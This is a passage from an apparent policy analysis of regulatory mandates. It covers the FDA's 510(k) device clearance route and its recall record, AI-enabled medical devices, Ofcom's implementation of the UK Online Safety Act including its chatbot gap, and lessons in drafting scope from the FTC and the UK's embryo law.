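Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the predicates of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh had 33 ancestors over seven generations. They could trace 52 of the 74 meshes with usable records back to products sold before 1976, but the records ran out for the rest. One mesh, Mersilene, had 183 descendants. Twelve of the 74 descended from meshes that manufacturers had recalled for flaws in design or materials. The law allows a recalled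 product to serve as a predicate unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded.

Manufacturers can also combine features from several predicates. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) found 95 devices in the chain of predicates behind DePuy's ASR XL hip, which the FDA cleared in 2008 without a clinical study. Each of its main features had appeared in an earlier hip, but no earlier hip had all of them. About 13 per cent of patients in England and Wales needed another operation within five years, more than four times the usual rate, and DePuy recalled the hip worldwide in 2010. In the same way, a surgical robot's chain of predicates can go back to ordinary hand tools. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) traced one version of the da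 Vinci robot through 50 devices in 15 product categories, including an operating table and a surgical sponge.

These cases were selected, and most 510(k) devices are much less unusual. GAO found that 86 per cent of those cleared from 2005 to 2007 had the same technological characteristics as a device already on the market. That finding is more reassuring about any single clearance than about a long series of them.

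### The evidence from recalls

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that involved a risk of death or serious harm. Eighty of the recalled devices (71 per cent) had come through the 510(k) route and 21 through premarket approval. AdvaMed, the device manufacturers' trade association, replied by citing other studies, one with industry ties, that had found the route to have a good safety record.

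The 71 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because far more devices take the 510(k) route. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) covers 28,556 devices that reached the market by either route between 2008 and 2017, 98.9 per cent of them through 510(k). If both groups had been equally prone to recall, 510(k) devices would have made up close to 99 per cent of recalls. After adjusting for how long each device had been on sale, the study found that approved devices were 2.7 times as likely as 510(k) devices to be recalled at any given time, and 7.3 times as likely to face one of the most serious recalls.

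This does not show that premarket approval makes devices more dangerous. A heart valve can kill a patient in ways a wheelchair can't, and the FDA also watches approved devices more closely after they go on sale. We can't tell from either study how many 510(k) devices would have failed if the FDA had demanded clinical evidence first.

Comparing 510(k) devices with one another is more useful. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia and colleagues, 2023) reports that, of 156 such devices that had undergone the most serious kind of recall, 44.1 per cent had used predicates with such a recall in their own history. Devices based on recalled predicates were more than six times as likely to face a serious recall themselves, according to ScienceBlog. Some of this may be because certain types of product often fail whatever their predicates, but it fits the worry that new devices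 inherit flaws from old ones. Kadakia and colleagues want Congress to stop manufacturers from using recalled predicates, a much smaller change than abolishing the 510(k) route.

Clinical evidence has limits too. Maryam Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices that the FDA had approved and found that most features of the devices and their trials did not predict later recalls, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Even with stricter review before sale, the FDA would therefore still depend on reports from hospitals afterwards.

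### Repairs and a rejected replacement

The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 was the first major fix. Until then, a manufacturer could start selling a device if the FDA had not objected within 90 days, so a shortage of reviewers helped manufacturers. The Act made them wait for the FDA's decision. It also let the FDA ask for clinical data in 510(k) reviews and finally defined substantial equivalence. A new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness.

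The shortage of reviewers now hurt manufacturers. Nearly 2,000 notices were waiting for review by 1993, and in 1994 the average clearance took 184 days. O'Reilly says his team would have opposed the 1976 law if it had foreseen such delays. He attributes the later improvement to the fees that manufacturers began to pay.

The FDA also learned that its new recall power was too slow for an emergency. In September 1980 it told Procter & Gamble to withdraw its Rely tampons, which government researchers had linked to toxic shock syndrome. O'Reilly, who took the call, answered that the FDA had not made the required finding, held the required hearing or issued the required order. The company withdrew Rely voluntarily. Congress made the recall procedure somewhat clearer in the early 1990s.

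Another repair dealt with devices that had no predicate. Under the 1976 Act, such a device fell into class III automatically, even if it was plainly low-risk. O'Reilly recalls that FDA reviewers got around this by treating some 510(k) notices as small applications for approval. The statute did not provide for this, so it was bureaucratic drift, though arguably in the public's interest. In 1997 Congress created the De Novo route, which lets the FDA judge a new low- or moderate-risk device on evidence about the device itself and put it in class I or II. That device can then serve as a predicate, so at least some chains of predicates now start with a device the FDA has evaluated.

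The old class III devices took longest. In 1990 Congress ordered the FDA either to move each type to a lower class or to set a schedule for requiring approval. GAO found 20 types still using the 510(k) route in October 2008. The FDA started a new programme in 2009 but missed its own target of 2015. By GAO's later count it finished in December 2019, 43 years after the original Act. Congress had set no final date in 1990, and outsiders had nothing like the citizen suits that forced the EPA to revise its lead standard.

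By then the FDA had turned down a more radical proposal. It had asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, to review the 510(k) route. In the National Academies' 2011 report, the institute concluded that the route tested similarity and could not be made to test safety, however well the FDA ran it. It recommended that the FDA stop modifying the route and design a replacement that combined review before sale with better monitoring afterwards. Jeffrey Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, said the agency did not think the route should be eliminated. AdvaMed said the conclusions did not deserve serious consideration, because they would replace a known system with an unspecified one.

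AdvaMed had a point about the missing design, and cost was another obstacle. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, quoted in HealthLeaders, put the FDA's cost at $18,200 for a 510(k) review and $870,000 for a premarket approval. About 2,825 devices a year took the 510(k) route in the decade that Dubin and colleagues studied. At those prices, reviewing them cost about $51 million a year, and premarket approval for all of them would have cost nearly $2.5 billion. The institute did not propose premarket approval for every device, but any serious test of safety would have cost more than a 510(k) comparison.

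Congress then moved the other way, ordering the FDA in 2012 to withdraw draft guidance on when a manufacturer must file again after changing a device. O'Reilly attributes the order to heavy lobbying by the industry. Michelle Tarver, the current head of the FDA's device centre, still defends the basic design, calling the three-class system "both durable and adaptable" in *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments* (2026). The system has lasted, and the broad definition of a device has let the FDA regulate robots and software without a new founding statute. But the route to market that made this easy often let new technology skip the test that Congress had designed for high-risk devices.

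### Software that changes after approval

The FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI by early 2025, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Rost (2026) in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Most were narrow programs, such as those that look for signs of disease in a scan, and most came through the 510(k) route. Rost reports that none used generative AI, which produces text or images.

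A manufacturer can improve a machine-learning program by retraining it on new data, but each significant change ordinarily needs a new submission to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, which let the FDA approve a range of future changes in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. For example, a company might plan to retrain a program that finds lung nodules to work with new scanners. If the retrained version still finds at least an agreed share of the nodules in a fixed set of test scans, the company can release it without going back to the FDA. To make the program look for broken ribs as well, the company must file again.

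Congress had apparently learned from the chains of equivalence. When another company cites the program as a predicate, the FDA must compare the new product with the version it originally reviewed, not one the manufacturer has changed under its plan, so unreviewed changes don't become the starting point for competitors.

The evidence on AI devices so far is thin. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that recalls were uncommon but tended to come soon after clearance, and that most involved products nobody had validated in patients. It suggests making clearances lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. This would give the manufacturer a reason to collect evidence, which a permanent clearance does not.

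The FDA has also narrowed its own reach. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises doctors is not a device if the doctor can check the basis for the advice. FDA guidance from 2022 generally treated a program as a device if it gave a single recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed this policy and said it would not enforce the device rules against such programs if only one recommendation made clinical sense and they met the other conditions. Because this is guidance, a later commissioner could tighten it again without a new law.

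A court has set a firmer limit on the FDA's authority over tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself, such as a hospital's own genetic test. The FDA had long said that these laboratory-developed tests were devices but mostly chose not to regulate them. As the tests became more complex and more widely used, it decided to regulate them, and in May 2024 it issued a rule that would have phased in the device requirements over four years. Laboratory and pathology associations sued. On 31 March 2025 a federal district court in Texas struck down the rule, holding that a device is a physical article and that a laboratory's test is a professional service. The judge followed *Loper Bright* in not deferring to the FDA's reading of the statute. Congress had considered bills to give the FDA this power but had not passed one.

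The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the old wording of its regulations. In 1969 the Supreme Court had read "drug" broadly enough to cover a paper disc that laboratories bought, but the Texas court did not extend "device" to tests that laboratories create. A hospital laboratory can therefore develop and run a genetic test without satisfying the FDA's device rules, which still apply to a company that sells a similar test as a kit.

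## How is Ofcom filling in the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act?

The Federal Radio Commission had to find staff and money after Congress put it in charge of radio. The United Kingdom avoided this by giving online safety to an existing regulator, Ofcom, which opened in 2003 and supervises television, radio, telephones, post and the use of radio frequencies. The *Online Safety Act 2023* added search engines and the websites and apps on which people share content to Ofcom's responsibilities. The Act's general purpose is to make these services safer for people in the UK.

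### From online harms to online safety

The plan dates from a government White Paper of April 2019, which proposed that internet companies owe their users a duty of care, enforced by a regulator. The White Paper left open whether the regulator would be a new body. Ministers said in February 2020 that they were inclined to choose Ofcom, and confirmed the choice in December. Ofcom had long weighed complaints about broadcasts against freedom of expression, was used to dealing with large companies, and could start sooner than a body with no staff.

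That experience was only partly relevant. A broadcaster needs a licence and chooses what it transmits. The Act covers more than 100,000 companies, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Sets Out Enforcement Approach as UK Online Safety Regime Takes Hold*, and their users write most of the content. Ofcom therefore judges whether a company has adequate systems for dealing with harmful content, rather than resolving complaints about individual posts.

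The plan changed most on legal speech. The White Paper covered some material that was legal but might harm adults. Under the Bill of 2022, ministers would have listed types of this material, and the largest platforms would have had to assess the risk from each type and state in their terms how they would treat it, which could have included leaving it up. Critics, many of them in the governing Conservative Party, expected platforms to delete legal speech anyway to stay out of trouble, and in November 2022 the government dropped these duties. The Act instead requires the largest platforms to apply their own terms consistently and give adults tools to filter out some content, such as posts that encourage self-harm. It kept the duties to protect children from legal but harmful content.

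The change removed an amendable list from the mandate before Ofcom had enforced anything. The main objection to the list was that a minister could have used it to bring new kinds of legal speech under regulation.

### Who fills which gap

Parliament wrote the duties into the Act but left most of the detail to Ofcom and to ministers.

| Decision | Who makes it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| What providers must achieve | Parliament | Only legislation can change it |
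| How they can achieve it | Ofcom, in codes and guidance | Ofcom must consult, and Parliament can reject a code |
| Which crimes they must work to prevent ("priority offences") | Parliament wrote the first list, and ministers can change it | Parliament must approve the change |
| Which services have extra duties | Ministers, by setting category thresholds | Ofcom must first do research and give advice |
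| Ofcom's strategic priorities | Ministers, in a published statement | Ofcom must consider the statement but need not obey it |
| Changes to Ofcom's draft codes | Ministers, by direction | Ministers need a reason that the Act allows |

Following a code is optional but safest, because a provider that takes the code's measures counts as having complied with the duty. A provider that uses another method must keep a record of how that method meets the duty. Children's charities have complained that this encourages companies to do only what the code lists. Ofcom can reduce the problem by adding measures, since the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets it amend, replace or withdraw a code after consulting ministers, providers and others.

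The Bill would have let a minister order changes to Ofcom's codes for reasons of public policy, which could mean almost anything, and this worried people who valued Ofcom's independence. Carnegie UK (2023), a charitable foundation that had campaigned for a duty of care, also objected to a clause that gave ministers emergency-like powers even when there was no emergency. Parliament narrowed the power over codes. Under section 44 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a minister can direct changes to most codes only to meet an international obligation, or for "exceptional reasons" relating to national security, public safety, public health or foreign relations. Ofcom must then publish an account of how it revised the draft, but the minister can then issue another direction. These limits do constrain ministers, but "public safety" is also open enough that a determined minister could stretch it.

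### One duty from statute to fine

Age checks for pornography show how the layers work together. Section 12 of the Act applies to services that carry users' content and that children are likely to use. If such a service allows pornography, it must use an age check that is "highly effective" at telling children from adults. PHB's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026) explains that sites that publish their own pornography have a similar duty under section 81, which began earlier, on 17 January 2025.

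The provider first assesses whether children can access its service. Only a provider that already has effective age checks may conclude that they can't. If children can access the service, it must assess the risk, considering which harmful material they might see, how likely they are to see it, how badly it could hurt them, and whether features such as recommendations or private messages increase the risk. It must keep this assessment up to date and revise it before making any significant change to the service.

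Ofcom's code then recommends that a site whose main purpose is pornography check every visitor's age before showing any. Parliament did not say how accurate a "highly effective" method must be. Ofcom's guidance asks for one that is technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. Comparing a visitor's face with a photo on an identity document can qualify, as can estimating age from a face, but ticking a box that says "I am over 18" cannot.

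If Ofcom thinks a provider has broken the duty, it issues a provisional decision, hears the provider's reply and then makes a final one. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The limit is therefore £18 million for a company with revenue of £50 million and £100 million for one with revenue of £1 billion.

Actual fines have been much lower. Within days of the section 12 duty taking effect in July 2025, Ofcom began investigating the providers of dozens of adult sites. Ofcom (2025) announced in December that it had fined one of these providers, AVS Group, £1 million for lacking robust age checks on its 18 sites and £50,000 for ignoring requests for information. Another case, Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of fapello.com's compliance* (2025), took nine months from opening to final decision. Ofcom (2026) announced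 in September that it had fined a provider £730,000. That provider has since introduced age checks.

### Why the duties started so late

*A guide to the OSA and its implementation* (2025) dates the first policy work to six years before the Act became law on 26 October 2023. The main duties could not take effect until Ofcom's codes were in place.

| Step | Illegal content | Protection of children |
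|---|---|---|
| Ofcom published draft codes | November 2023 | May 2024 |
| Ofcom published final codes | December 2024 | April 2025 |
| Duties became enforceable | 17 March 2025 | 25 July 2025 |

Parliament caused much of this delay. Ofcom had been preparing since 2020 and published its first drafts two weeks after the Act passed. But the Act required it to study the risks, consult widely, and send each code to ministers and then to Parliament. Parliament allowed 18 months for this work, and Ofcom finished the children's codes just before the deadline.

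Ofcom also chose to start with measures it already had good evidence for and add others later. In June 2025 it proposed more, including "hash matching", in which a platform compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. The consultation document, Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2025), has since become a final statement that strengthens the codes. Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. More than a year passed between the proposal and the deadline, although Ofcom needed no new law. In November 2026 it proposed tougher rules on child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). If these rules take as long, they will apply in 2028.

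In *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for members of Parliament, Woodhouse (2026) expects the Act to be in full effect by mid-2027, nearly four years after it passed. Critics are therefore right that the system is slow, but speeding it up would have required a different statute as well as a faster regulator.

### Wikipedia and the category thresholds

The extra duties for big platforms, known as Category 1 services, were delayed the most. Ministers set the thresholds in regulations that took effect on 27 February 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025). A service is in Category 1 if it has a system for recommending content and more than 34 million monthly users in the UK. The threshold drops to 7 million if users can also forward or share content.

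The drafters had social media in mind, but Wikipedia has well over 7 million British users, and some of its editing tools might count as recommending content. Category 1 services must let adults verify their identity and screen out unverified users. Wikipedia's volunteers mostly write under pseudonyms and correct one another's work. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that runs the site, feared that a malicious user could verify an account and then stop unverified volunteers from fixing false statements. It said it might have to turn away about three-quarters of its British readers to stay below the Category 1 threshold.

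The foundation asked the High Court to strike down the thresholds, and lost in August 2025. The judge held that the minister had been entitled to follow Ofcom's advice, and noted that Ofcom had not yet decided whether Wikipedia was in Category 1. But he added that his ruling did not permit Ofcom and the minister to run the system in a way that seriously impeded Wikipedia. If the Category 1 duties did so, he said, the minister might have to amend the thresholds or exempt the site.

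Campaigners for stricter regulation objected that the same thresholds left out small forums that encourage suicide. Parliament had amended the Bill so that ministers could put a small service in Category 1 because of its features alone, and the campaigners wanted ministers to use that power for these forums. The minister followed Ofcom's advice and chose thresholds that only large services meet. Small forums still have to deal with illegal content, but they are exempt from the extra duties. User numbers are easy to check but a poor guide to danger, so the thresholds may cover an encyclopedia but not a suicide forum. Ministers can correct the thresholds without a new Act.

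The litigation delayed Ofcom's register of categorised services, which it had planned to publish in summer 2025. *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a running log by the law firm Reed Smith, shows that Ofcom was still consulting on the Category 1 duties in July 2026.

This delay matters to the argument about free speech because the strongest protections for speech are among the Category 1 duties. These protections require the largest platforms to take account of journalism and content important to democracy when deciding what to remove. Other providers need only have regard to freedom of expression. The duties that lead platforms to remove or hide content therefore took effect well before the ones that would limit this.

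By December 2025 a petition to repeal the Act had 550,138 signatures, according to Westminster Brief's *Online Safety Act 2023 Repeal*. In *Online Safety Act Parliamentary Petition Debate Briefing*, Baker and Killock (2025) told members of Parliament about people who found lawful posts removed or hidden behind age checks. Platforms have reason to remove lawful posts, since they risk a large fine if they leave illegal material up and usually lose little if they take down a lawful post. The government refused to repeal the Act. Children's charities supported the Act in the same month, and the Children's Coalition for Online Safety's *Protecting childhood online* (2025) called it an essential foundation.

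### Fines, fees and large platforms

Ofcom (2025) reported in October that it had opened 21 investigations since March, covering 69 sites and apps, including 4chan, an American message board, which it fined £20,000. A year later, Griffiths (2026), the head of Ofcom's online safety group, told a House of Lords committee in a letter, *Online Safety Act*, that Ofcom had issued 31 fines against 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2 per cent of the total.

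Most of the companies Ofcom fined were small and based overseas. Some had no assets in the UK and were structured to be hard to pursue. Ofcom can ask a court to block a site or cut off its payments, but only while the site is breaking its duties. A site that ignores a fine and then blocks British visitors is therefore safe from such an order, even if it could reopen to them the next day. Griffiths suggested that Parliament allow orders in these cases and consider letting Ofcom demand urgent action without going to court first. These changes are up to Parliament because Ofcom can rewrite its codes when they fail but can't give itself stronger powers.

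The law has had some effect despite the unpaid fines. Digital Watch's *Ofcom tightens online safety enforcement across major platforms* (2026) reports that most major pornography services now either check ages or restrict access from the UK. That is a large change in the services' behaviour, but it does not show how many children get around the checks.

Critics also think Ofcom is too gentle with the biggest platforms, which it often handles through private discussion. Ofcom replies in *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* that it picks whichever tool will make users safer soonest and keeps formal investigations for the most serious cases. X, for example, now reports to Ofcom every quarter on what it does when users flag suspected hate and terror content. Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026) announced the first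 of these reports in October.

Discussions may well be quicker than litigation, but outsiders cannot compare what Ofcom accepted with what it could have won. This evidence falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture. Small pornography sites with no age checks were the easiest cases to prove, so the early fines may be weak evidence of Ofcom's attitude to large companies. Two newer cases are a better test, though both are too recent to judge. In September, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into Aylo, which runs Pornhub. In October, Ofcom (2026) began another into whether Meta had properly assessed the risks of a feature called Instagram Instants before launching it.

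Large companies also pay for Ofcom's work. Ofcom first funded the work with income from radio spectrum licences, and it must recover that money from providers. Since the 2026–27 financial year, providers with at least £250 million in qualifying worldwide revenue and at least £10 million in UK revenue have owed an annual fee. Ministers set the £250 million threshold on Ofcom's advice. Fees protect Ofcom from the kind of budget cuts that weakened the EPA in the early 1980s. They have also helped with enforcement, because Ofcom had to establish each large company's revenue to calculate its fee, and the same figure determines the maximum fine.

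### The chatbot gap

Parliament defined a "user-to-user service" in the *Online Safety Act 2023* as one on which a user may encounter content that another user has created, uploaded or shared. This describes social media well, but not a chatbot that writes its own answers for one person.

Ofcom told companies in 2024 that the Act already covered some generative AI. A chatbot that searches the web can count as a search service, and an AI-made picture that someone posts on social media counts as that user's content. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot if it lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases and does not generate pornography. Two chatbots could therefore pose the same danger to a suicidal teenager, but only the provider of the one that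 searched the web would have duties under the Act.

The gap became a political problem in January 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to make sexualised images of women and children. Ofcom opened an investigation into X as a social media company. In early February, Ofcom decided not to investigate xAI, the company that provided Grok as a separate app, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. Ofcom did not try to stretch the definition the way the FCC had with cable television.

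On 16 February the government promised to bring chatbots under the duties on illegal content, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). It chose to do this through a ministerial power, which Parliament granted in the Crime and Policing Act of 29 April 2026. Ministers can now amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to cover AI services, but only to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI to commit priority offences. Any new duties must resemble those already in the Online Safety Act, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.

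The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) argues that ministers did not yet have the evidence to write detailed duties and should not have to wait for another suitable bill. This is a fair argument for delegating, and the limits on the power make it narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. But delegating has not been especially quick. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on which AI services to cover and what to require of them. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) gives a closing date of 26 January 2027 and promises regulations later that year. The gap will therefore stay open for more than a year after the Grok images appeared.

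### Children's access and ministers' powers

Parliament passed a second law on the same day in April, the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*. Many members of the House of Lords wanted it to ban children under 16 from social media. The government resisted, as DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act* (2026) recounts, and the two Houses compromised by giving ministers a broad power and a duty to use it. Ministers may set an age below which internet services must keep children out, or require services to limit children's hours of use or their access to features such as contact with strangers. Ofcom's role in writing these rules is to provide research and advice when ministers ask, and to publish the advice.

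The Act required ministers to make whatever rules they considered appropriate after a public consultation. They had three months to report progress and a further year to put the first rules before Parliament, with six more months available if they explained the delay. The government announced a ban in June and put the regulations before Parliament on 8 December, just over seven months after the Act passed.

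The other changes of 2026 took different legal routes.

| Change | Legal route | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms must remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | Statute | Enacted in April |
| Chatbots must deal with illegal content | Ministerial regulations | Under consultation |
| Under-16s may not hold accounts on covered social media | Ministerial regulations | Awaiting Parliament's approval |
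| Phones and tablets must have built-in protections against nude images of children | Statute | Promised in September |

If both Houses agree, the under-16 rules will start on 26 May 2027. Ofcom has until 7 May to identify the large services they cover, according to EconoTimes' *UK Lays Rules That Would Raise Social Media Account Age to 16* (2026). These include TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Discord but not messaging apps (Smalley, *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media*, 2026). Nobody knows yet whether the age checks will work or where the excluded children will go instead.

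Iptegrity's *UK to have children's social media ban by summer 2027* calls the new powers "sweeping". Parliament's approval is a limited check because members can accept or reject regulations but cannot amend them. A future minister could also change the age or the list of services without a new Act, so the power is as open to coalitional drift as the FCC's labels for broadband were. The government argues that technology changes faster than Parliament can legislate, and the seven months from Act to regulations support that argument. Ofcom's codes took more than twice as long, partly because Ofcom had to gather evidence and consult on each one.

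## Which statutory clauses let a mandate change without losing its purpose?

The Online Safety Act sets Ofcom's remit through fixed definitions, amendable lists and user-number thresholds, while the American radio and clean air laws relied on broad tests. The legislature's choice among these methods affects who can later change a regulator's scope, how quickly and in which direction.

### Four ways to write scope

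An open standard is the quickest clause to extend, because the agency can apply it to something new without asking anyone first. The agency's next leaders can narrow it just as easily, and a court can overrule either reading. An agency may also decline to use the standard. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to list hazardous air pollutants (defined as those likely to cause deaths or serious illness) and to limit each one with an "ample margin of safety". For a substance with no known safe level, that could have meant closing an industry. By 1990 the agency had listed only eight pollutants.

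Congress then wrote 189 pollutants into the Act and let the EPA add or remove them. An amendable list gives firms more certainty than a standard, and an agency or minister can usually change it within a year or two. Critics of the original Online Safety Bill feared additions, while environmentalists worry that the EPA will remove pollutants. A legislature can prevent either kind of change by allowing only removals or only additions.

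A closed list or fixed definition changes only when the legislature passes another law. No minister or timid regulator can narrow it, but its coverage can still shrink through policy drift, as new technology falls outside the original wording. This happened with the Online Safety Act, which left a gap in its coverage of chatbots.

A threshold stays useful only if someone keeps the number up to date. American companies must notify the government before large mergers. Congress set the main threshold at $15 million in 1976 and left it there until 2000, while inflation brought ever smaller deals under the law. It then raised the threshold to $50 million and tied it to the size of the economy, which had brought it to $126.4 million by 2025. This kind of index works when legislators know what will make the number outdated. A compute threshold can become too low as cheaper chips push ordinary models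 over it, or too high as better training methods let capable models stay under it.

The four regulators' mandates grew through different combinations of these clauses.

| Regulator | Scope clause | Who extended it, and to what | Time taken | Where it slipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio regulators | Open standard | Commissioners, to network contracts | 3 years from inquiry to rules | Broadband's legal label changed with the majority |
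| EPA (air) | Open standard with a duty to act | The agency, after a lawsuit, to greenhouse gases | 10 years from petition to finding | A later administration reread the same words |
| FDA (devices) | Broad definition, with old products exempt | FDA reviewers, to products like the old ones | Weeks or months for each product | Some high-risk devices avoided the test of safety |
| Ofcom | Fixed definitions, amendable lists and user thresholds | Parliament and ministers, to chatbots | More than a year, and unfinished | Thresholds may cover Wikipedia but miss small suicide forums |

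The radio and clean air standards are about equally broad, but the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to act once it finds a danger, and radio law contained no comparable duty. The EPA's duty let outsiders sue an administrator who was unwilling to act.

### "Unfair methods of competition"

Congress was vague on purpose when it founded the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to stop companies from destroying competition. Legislators considered listing the practices they wanted to ban, such as selling below cost to ruin a rival. They gave up because, as House and Senate negotiators wrote, "there is no limit to human inventiveness in this field." Congress instead declared "unfair methods of competition" unlawful and told five commissioners to prevent them.

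The Supreme Court soon took away much of this freedom. *FTC v. Gratz* (1920) concerned a firm that sold steel ties and jute bagging for wrapping cotton bales, and refused to sell the ties to anyone who did not also buy a matching amount of bagging. The Court held that judges, not the Commission, would ultimately decide what "unfair" meant. It limited the word to practices that people already regarded as dishonest or oppressive, or that threatened to create a monopoly. Justice Louis Brandeis, who had advised President Wilson on the law, objected that Congress had wanted the Commission to stop harmful practices early. On the majority's reading, the Commission could do little about newly invented practices, which were the reason Congress had avoided a list.

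A second ruling, in 1931, weakened the Commission more. The Raladam company advertised Marmola, an obesity remedy made from thyroid extract, as safe, and the Commission ordered it to stop. The Court set the order aside because nobody had proved that the advertisements hurt Raladam's competitors, and misleading customers was not enough without that proof. Congress responded in 1938 by adding "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to the Act, so that the Commission could protect consumers directly. The Court itself abandoned the narrow view it had taken in *Gratz*, beginning with a 1934 case about penny candy sold to children as a lottery.

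The same kind of drafting thus had opposite results at two agencies. The Supreme Court read "unfair" narrowly for the FTC in 1920 but read "public interest" broadly for the FCC in 1943. Founders who give an agency an open standard are partly guessing how future judges will interpret it.

Congress also limited how the FTC could use its mandate. A 1975 law confirmed that the agency could make general rules against unfair practices, and in 1978 it proposed to ban television advertising aimed at children too young to understand what an advertisement is. Broadcasters, toy makers and cereal companies lobbied hard against the plan, and a *Washington Post* editorial mocked the agency as a "national nanny". In 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, which briefly closed it, and then passed a law that stopped it from basing the children's rule on unfairness.

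That December the FTC adopted a narrower test, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1994. Under this test, a practice is unfair only if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The industry's lobbying clearly contributed to the change, but the new test also gave firms a much better idea of what the law prohibited. No legislator could have drafted it in 1914, because it grew out of 80 years of cases.

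### Embryos and the 14-day limit

Britain mixed open and closed clauses more carefully in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, and many people were uneasy about laboratories keeping human embryos. The Act made it a crime to create or use an embryo outside the body without a licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA).

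There were some things the HFEA could never license. The best known is keeping an embryo for more than 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes sooner. The primitive streak is a line of cells that marks the start of the body's main axis, and an embryo can rarely split into twins after it forms. Embryo research was lawful only for five purposes, including treating infertility and understanding miscarriage. Ministers could make regulations, with Parliament's approval, to add purposes that concerned knowledge about disease or the development of embryos. They could also prohibit further uses of embryos, but they couldn't lift the 14-day limit.

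In 1998 American researchers isolated stem cells from human embryos, and scientists hoped to use them to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. None of the five purposes clearly allowed research toward that goal. Ministers proposed adding research into serious diseases and their treatment, and the House of Commons agreed by 366 votes to 174. The change took effect in January 2001, a little over two years after the discovery.

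The fixed part of the Act caused more trouble. It defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", but scientists make a cloned embryo without fertilisation, by replacing an egg's nucleus with one from an ordinary body cell. Bruno Quintavalle, of the Pro-Life Alliance, argued that cloned embryos therefore fell outside the Act. A High Court judge agreed in November 2001, which left human cloning with no regulator. Within weeks, Parliament passed an emergency law against placing a cloned embryo in a woman.

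The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against Quintavalle in 2003. Lord Bingham reasoned that Parliament had meant to regulate live human embryos outside the body, and had mentioned fertilisation only because it knew of no other way to make one. He wrote that an old law about dogs could not cover cats, but could cover an animal that people only later came to regard as a dog. The Texas court that refused in 2025 to treat a laboratory's test as a medical device was much less willing to extend its statute's wording.

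Parliament allowed one more extension in advance, through amendments in 2008 that let ministers permit a treatment for serious mitochondrial disease. Mothers pass on this disease through faulty DNA in their mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy. The treatment moves the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. An expert panel convened by the HFEA reviewed the safety evidence three times between 2011 and 2014, and both Houses approved the regulations by large majorities in February 2015. The HFEA must still approve each patient. By July 2025 doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births.

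Elected members voted on each extension after a public argument about it, though opponents of embryo research can fairly say that each one made the next easier and that a law about infertility came to cover much else. The fixed limits probably helped, because members could vote for stem-cell research knowing that no minister could extend it to three-week-old embryos. The HFEA also had an easier job than most regulators, because it deals with roughly a hundred clinics and a few laboratories.

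Fixed limits have drawbacks when the science changes. In 1990 nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for 14 days, so the 14-day rule did not restrict researchers. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days and had to stop. The HFEA recommended in 2024 that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days, which requires a new Act. Researchers can also assemble stem cells into structures that resemble early embryos, but the limit does not apply to these because the HFEA does not regard them as embryos under the Act.

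### Deadlines

A power to regulate something new is no use if the regulator never uses it. Yackee and Yackee (2019) linked American statutes to the rules that agencies issued over forty years, and found that many authorisations to regulate never led to a binding rule. Legislators can use timing clauses in a statute to press an agency to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* describes the American options, which range from a general duty to act "within a reasonable time", through suggested dates and binding deadlines, to penalties for lateness.

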